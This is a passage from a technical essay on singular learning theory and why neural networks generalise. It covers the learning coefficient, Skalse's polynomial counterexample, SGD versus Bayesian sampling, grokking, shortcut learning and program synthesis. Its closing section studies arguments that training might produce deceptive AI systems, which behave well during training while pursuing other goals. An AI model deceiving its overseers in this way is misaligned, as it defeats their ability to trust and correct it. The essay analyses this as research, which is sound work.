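The model does prefer x⁴, but because of the multiplicity m rather than λ. Suppose there are enough different inputs to determine all five coefficients. The loss then behaves like a sum of five squares, each with its own weights, so λ is the sum of five contributions. Every coefficient contributes ½, including those that are zero, for which Lin's formula for products of powers gives ½ however many weights are multiplied together. Each of the five functions therefore has λ = 5/2. Their multiplicities differ because a zero coefficient made of k weights adds k − 1 to m, which gives m = 11 for x⁴ and m = 7 for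 the constant function.

The difference in multiplicity can still matter a great deal. If the weights are uniform between −2 and 2, the settings whose coefficients are all within 0.001 of those of x⁴ have about 120 times the prior mass of the settings equally close to the constant function, because a product of five random weights is much more likely to be close to zero than a single weight is.

Skalse says the same would happen with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points. His model meets the conditions of the theory, yet it prefers functions that most people would call complicated. So those conditions alone cannot explain why neural networks prefer simple functions.

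### A model that favours any chosen number

A smaller example changes λ itself. Suppose a model estimates the mean μ of Gaussian data with variance 1 through a parameter u, where

μ = c + (u − c)³

and c is a constant that the designer fixes in advance. Each value of u gives a different mean, and every mean is possible, so the model contains the same distributions for every c. If the true mean is μ₀, the excess loss is (μ − μ₀)²/2.

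- If μ₀ = c, this is the earlier model with mean w³ and a true mean of 0, with w = u − c, so λ = 1/6.
- If μ₀ is any other number, μ changes at a nonzero rate as u changes. The excess loss is quadratic near its minimum, so λ = 1/2.

The penalty is therefore smaller for a true mean of c than for any other mean. A uniform prior on u also favors c. The mean μ is within 0.001 of c whenever u is within 0.1 of c, but it is within 0.001 of c + 1 only when u is within about 0.0003 of c + 1. Means within 0.001 of c therefore have about 300 times the prior mass of means within 0.001 of c + 1.

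The preference comes from the flat part of the map from u to μ, which the designer can put anywhere. If c = 0, it looks like a sensible preference for simplicity, since it favours no effect until the data show one, but it is just as strong if c = 0.58213.

One could object that a model with c = 0.58213 is itself complicated, because it contains a complicated number. By the coding theorem, a map with a long description can give a lot of prior mass to a complex output. Skalse's polynomial avoids this objection because the whole model takes one line to write and still prefers x⁴.

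### The missing fact about neural networks

Several replies to Skalse narrowed the disagreement. Murfet separated two questions. The first is how models with far more parameters than they seem to need can generalise at all, when criteria such as BIC penalise every parameter. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first, if its assumptions about large samples and Bayesian training hold, but agrees that it does not answer the second.

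Murfet argues that the theory still makes the question about neural networks more precise. For a single random draw from the posterior, the average loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is the loss of the best setting. The other new quantity, ν, is the singular fluctuation. Given the posterior, the log-probability of each training example varies from draw to draw, and ν is half the sum of these variances. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν and λ are both d/2, so the excess loss is d/n, as in the section on PAC-Bayes bounds. In Murfet's version, the question is why L₀, λ and ν are small when neural networks learn from natural data. Skalse accepts that this step is not trivial, but thinks that studying the parameter-function map leads more directly to an answer.

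Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the claim that the theory ignores that map, because λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map together. He is right about this, and the cubic example shows how strong the dependence can be. But Watanabe's theorems hold for any analytic map, so they do not show that a neural network's map is a good one.

In the cubic example, changing c reverses which of two solutions has the lower λ. If c = 0, a mean of 0 has λ = 1/6 and a mean of 1 has λ = 1/2. If c = 1, the values are swapped. Another reply suggested that the choice of architecture may affect λ in the same limited way as the choice of universal machine affects Kolmogorov complexity, but the example shows that no general rule can guarantee that two solutions keep the same order.

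As in the section on random parameters, the argument is circular if "simple" means "has a small λ", because by that definition even a model that favours 0.58213 prefers simple solutions. To say something about neural networks, we need a separate measure of simplicity and a reason why it agrees with λ in networks. One commenter sketched such a reason. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four is learning from them. The fourth unit is unnecessary, so its outgoing weights can be zero while its incoming weights vary freely, or it can duplicate another unit and the two can split the outgoing weights in any proportion. These extra ways to compute the same function lower λ.

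Two results from the previous section prove that, in ReLU networks and noisy Turing machines, λ is at most about half the number of parameters in the smallest network or program that performs the task. So a solution that needs few parameters has a small λ. The converse does not follow, because error correction can give a longer program a smaller λ than a shorter one.

The participants ended up with similar views. Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, called the polynomial pathological and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to correlate reasonably well in practice. Skalse also thinks that a small λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he argues that this is an extra assumption, and that once one makes it, his own explanation doesn't need λ. He argues that random weights usually give simple functions, and that training resembles drawing random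 weights until they fit the data.

But his explanation also needs a fact about neural networks, because, as another commenter pointed out, the upper bound from the coding theorem holds for polynomials too. Neural networks differ in how many useful simple functions receive a high probability, and neither the coding theorem nor Watanabe's theorems explain that.

### Memorising and general solutions

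The clearest test would compare two algorithms in the same network. Networks trained on modular addition allow this comparison because they often memorise the training examples first and only much later learn a method that works on all inputs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Lakkapragada estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) before and after this change in the 168 networks from the section on Bayesian inference. The networks were trained on 40% of the possible pairs, about 1,120 examples. At that sample size, lowering the LLC by 1 lowers the free energy by 7.0 nats, the same as lowering the loss by 0.006 nats per example. Because the memorising solution already fits the training data well, a difference in LLC could determine which of the two solutions has the lower free energy. But, as before, the free energy only weakly predicted the timing of the change.

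Lakkapragada also found that the LLC increases with the size of the problem. For two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, the theoretical value is 100r − 0.5r², and the estimates followed 87.3r − 0.43r², which is 11% to 13% lower. For networks that compress data through a narrow layer, the estimates grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of independent dimensions in the data (R² = 0.998). In both experiments, however, the network grew along with the problem. The results therefore show that the LLC tracks the size of a model, but not that the simpler of two algorithms has a smaller LLC within the same architecture.

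A preliminary result is evidence against this. Lakkapragada fitted a sine-wave problem with a wide ReLU network, which memorised the data, and with a linear model built from sine and cosine functions, which generalised. The memorising network had the lower estimated LLC. The evidence is weak because the two models had different architectures and Lakkapragada mentions the result only in a footnote. But we should expect this result if λ measures unused capacity, because a wide network can have a lot of unused capacity even when it has memorised its data.

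Even if the general solution did have a lower LLC, grokking would be hard to reconcile with Bayesian sampling. If its LLC were lower by 10, then with 1,120 examples and equal training loss, the posterior odds in its favour would be about 10³⁰ to 1, ignoring constants. A sampler from the posterior would practically never memorise, but real networks do. One commenter on Skalse's critique argued that this shows training and sampling are very different. Skalse replied that memorisation has some probability under the posterior too, and asked whether it occurs more often than that probability predicts. No one in the discussion had measured this.

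### Stochastic gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of data. Skalse does not criticise the theory for replacing SGD with Bayesian inference, partly because he had helped compare the two. Murfet sees a larger difference between SGD and Bayesian inference than Skalse does.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network for each experiment. Each copy started from new random weights and trained until it classified every training example correctly. They counted two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to a fixed set of test inputs. They then compared how often training found each function with the probability of getting that function by drawing random weights until the network fits the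 training set. Drawing weights this way would take far too long, so they estimated the probability with a Gaussian process, as in the earlier image experiments.

The two probabilities were similar for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images, film reviews and radar data, and for SGD and four other optimisers. The Bayesian probabilities of the functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training mostly found the few functions with the highest probabilities, which also had low test error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior over functions is the main reason networks generalise, while the optimiser and the batch size have smaller effects.

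This evidence is limited because the Gaussian process only approximates the finite networks that people train, and because the researchers calculated Bayesian probabilities for the cross-entropy loss only for functions that training had found. They could therefore miss a function that the posterior favours but training never reaches. The result also concerns thresholded labels, and the earlier section on random parameters showed that λ is zero for every thresholded function. The agreement therefore supports a preference based on prior mass but doesn't test λ.

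*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two later experiments with conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network classified all its training examples correctly. The resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained by SGD, but the experiment used at most 32 training examples and two classes because the method becomes too slow with more. Yang and colleagues used a simulation method from physics on larger datasets. They found that most weight settings with low training loss generalised about as well as networks trained by carefully tuned SGD, or better, although this effect disappeared in one of their examples when the networks were wide enough.

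Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each equal to 1 or −1, so the number of settings is finite. To estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Each time the walk reaches a combination, it becomes less likely to return there. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the size of these reductions indicates roughly how many settings give each combination. Among the settings that classify every training image correctly, almost all have a test accuracy close to a single value, which they compared with the accuracy of gradient training.

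The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the number of images grew, so the architecture's preference seems to explain more of the result when there are more data. But the prior matters most when there are few data, and gradient training seems to add its own preference there. Binary weights and 600 images are far from modern training, so it is unclear whether the trend continues.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect SGD to differ from Bayesian sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares SGD with Langevin dynamics, a random process that samples from the posterior. The two would match if the gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space. The chance of ending in a particular minimum would then be proportional to its Bayesian evidence.

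In degenerate models, the noise does not have this property. In the trough, the second weight doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero on every batch, and SGD leaves it at its starting value forever. The posterior spreads it evenly over its range. In the cross, where the model's mean is w₁·w₂ and the true mean is 0, SGD behaves differently again. Suppose each step uses one data point and has size η, and let s be twice the difference between the model's mean and that data point. The step then multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly

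1 − η²s².

Each noisy step therefore brings the two weights closer in size, while the loss keeps their product near zero, so the weights drift towards the centre. With η = 0.01, moving from w₁ = 1 to w₁ = 0.1 takes about 23,000 steps. Without noise, gradient descent would stay at the first point it reached on an axis. So in this model SGD favours the most degenerate point even more strongly than the posterior does, for reasons unrelated to volume.

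Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably doesn't amount to sampling from the posterior. Even Langevin dynamics would need unrealistically long runs to do so. SGD also departs from the posterior density at small scales, which is a serious problem for λ because λ is defined by what happens at arbitrarily small scales. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) supports a weaker claim. It models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which degenerate parts of the loss surface affect how easily the weights move. The paper reports that, with reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior (one with the likelihood raised to some power), adjusted for which regions SGD can reach. The learning coefficient is therefore relevant to SGD near a solution, but it doesn't determine which solution SGD reaches.

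### When simple rules fail on new data

Whether simple rules generalise depends on the data. Skalse assumes that real problems tend to have simple solutions and says that mathematics cannot establish this. Even if he is right, a simple rule can fit the training data well for the wrong reason. For example, a network trained to distinguish water birds from land birds can classify them by the background instead of the bird.

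Marty and colleagues predict when a network will use such a shortcut. They assume that it chooses the rule with the shortest two-part code for N examples:

bits to describe the rule + N · (extra bits per example because the rule predicts imperfectly)

If the correct rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per example, it gives the shorter total code once there are more than 10,000 examples. This tradeoff is similar to the one between loss and λ·log n, except that the rule's description length does not grow with the number of examples.

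They tested this by training networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour that was related to the answer in the training data, and a small watermark. The colour was easy to learn but unreliable, while the watermarks predicted the answer well but required the network to memorise many patterns. To measure the complexity of each rule, they scrambled the other features, trained networks on increasing amounts of data, and added up the extra loss before the networks had learned the rule. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched rules had a correlation of 0.976.

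Networks that could use either colour or shape used colour when data were scarce and shape when there were more. Networks that could use either shape or watermarks used shape at intermediate dataset sizes and watermarks when there were more data. So a preference for simple rules protected the networks from relying on the complicated watermarks but made them prone to relying on the simple colours.

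In this experiment, a simple rule is one that a network learns from few examples. The prediction is not circular, because the researchers measure each rule separately and then predict the outcome of a competition between them. But the experiment does not show that networks prefer rules that are simple by some independent standard, and it does not use λ.

### Furman's program-synthesis hypothesis

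*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) proposes a stronger version of the claim, that deep learning succeeds because training searches for simple programs, made of small reusable parts, that explain the data. A program here means any computation built from pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. Furman says the idea is widespread among researchers at leading AI companies but rarely written down.

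The most direct evidence comes from looking inside networks. When a small transformer learns addition modulo 113, its weights show little structure while it is memorising. Around the time it begins to generalise, a method like the Clock algorithm appears in them. InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, has a neuron that responds to dog heads and receives strong input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. It also combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies into a car detector.

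Furman also cites indirect evidence. Some functions that deep networks compute with few weights would need exponentially many in a shallow network, and programs typically compute these functions step by step. A network can memorise random labels and still generalise when trained on real ones, as a learner that prefers simple programs would. Networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations, which could mean that they find similar programs.

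This shows that networks can learn algorithms, but not that they usually do, or that they prefer simple ones. Furman acknowledges both limits, and that researchers rarely find such clear structure. He suggests that the structure may be there in a form that current tools miss, and compares researchers to neuroscientists trying to understand a games console by removing transistors one at a time. He may be right, but this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a network that nobody can interpret then doesn't count against it. The modular addition example is also weaker evidence for the role of degeneracy than it may seem, because Furman attributes the change of solution to weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and a small norm is different from a small λ.

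One commenter objected that every network is already a program, and that networks with the same architecture all have the same length, so the claim should be about simple functions. Furman replied that a network is more like a configurable chip, whose settings all have the same length but can produce simple or complicated circuits. Two settings that compute the same function can also respond differently to further training. But Furman has no precise definition of the effective program, and one is hard to find because the weights can change gradually from one algorithm to another, with no obvious point at which the program changes.

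Another objection was that a preference for short programs should be the same for every problem, yet architecture and data augmentation both affect how well networks generalise. A researcher trained in program synthesis expected networks to find fairly simple solutions, but not the simplest. Like biological systems, these solutions would have useful modules with some fragile connections between them.

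The most important objection to the link with Bayesian inference is that some functions are easy to describe but hard to find. Suppose the answer is the parity of 10 unknown bits out of 50. There are about 10 billion ways to choose them, so a Bayesian learner that considers only these possibilities needs to learn 33 bits, which takes a few dozen examples. According to one commenter, gradient training needs a number of steps close to 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. The same commenter recalled an experiment in which networks had to combine the answers to several simple image problems into a single parity. The networks stopped learning at about four problems, but learned with up to 20 when they also received the intermediate answers.

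Furman agrees that Bayesian learning differs substantially from SGD, and adds that functions built like cryptographic random-number generators would be even harder for SGD to learn. He guesses that the Bayesian account explains most of what networks learn, and that the rest depends on which programs lie on a downhill path from the ones a network has already learned. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a theorem.

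### Arguments about deceptive AI systems

Some AI safety researchers use simplicity bias to estimate how likely training is to produce a deceptive system, one that behaves well in training only to serve some other goal. They argue that many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour, so training may settle on whichever is simplest to represent. Singular learning theory can make part of this argument precise, because the prior mass of a kind of solution measures how much of weight space it occupies under the prior. But nobody seems to have measured this for systems with the same behaviour but different goals, and the theory does not predict which would occupy more. A deceptive system has to do extra reasoning, but in the Turing-machine model a longer program can have a smaller λ than a shorter one, and the order of two solutions can change with the parameterisation. Small differences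 in training loss can also matter more than λ. With a million samples, a difference of 1 in λ has the same effect on the posterior as a difference in loss of 0.000014 nats per sample. These comparisons also describe only the posterior, and gradient training may never reach the solution that the posterior favours.
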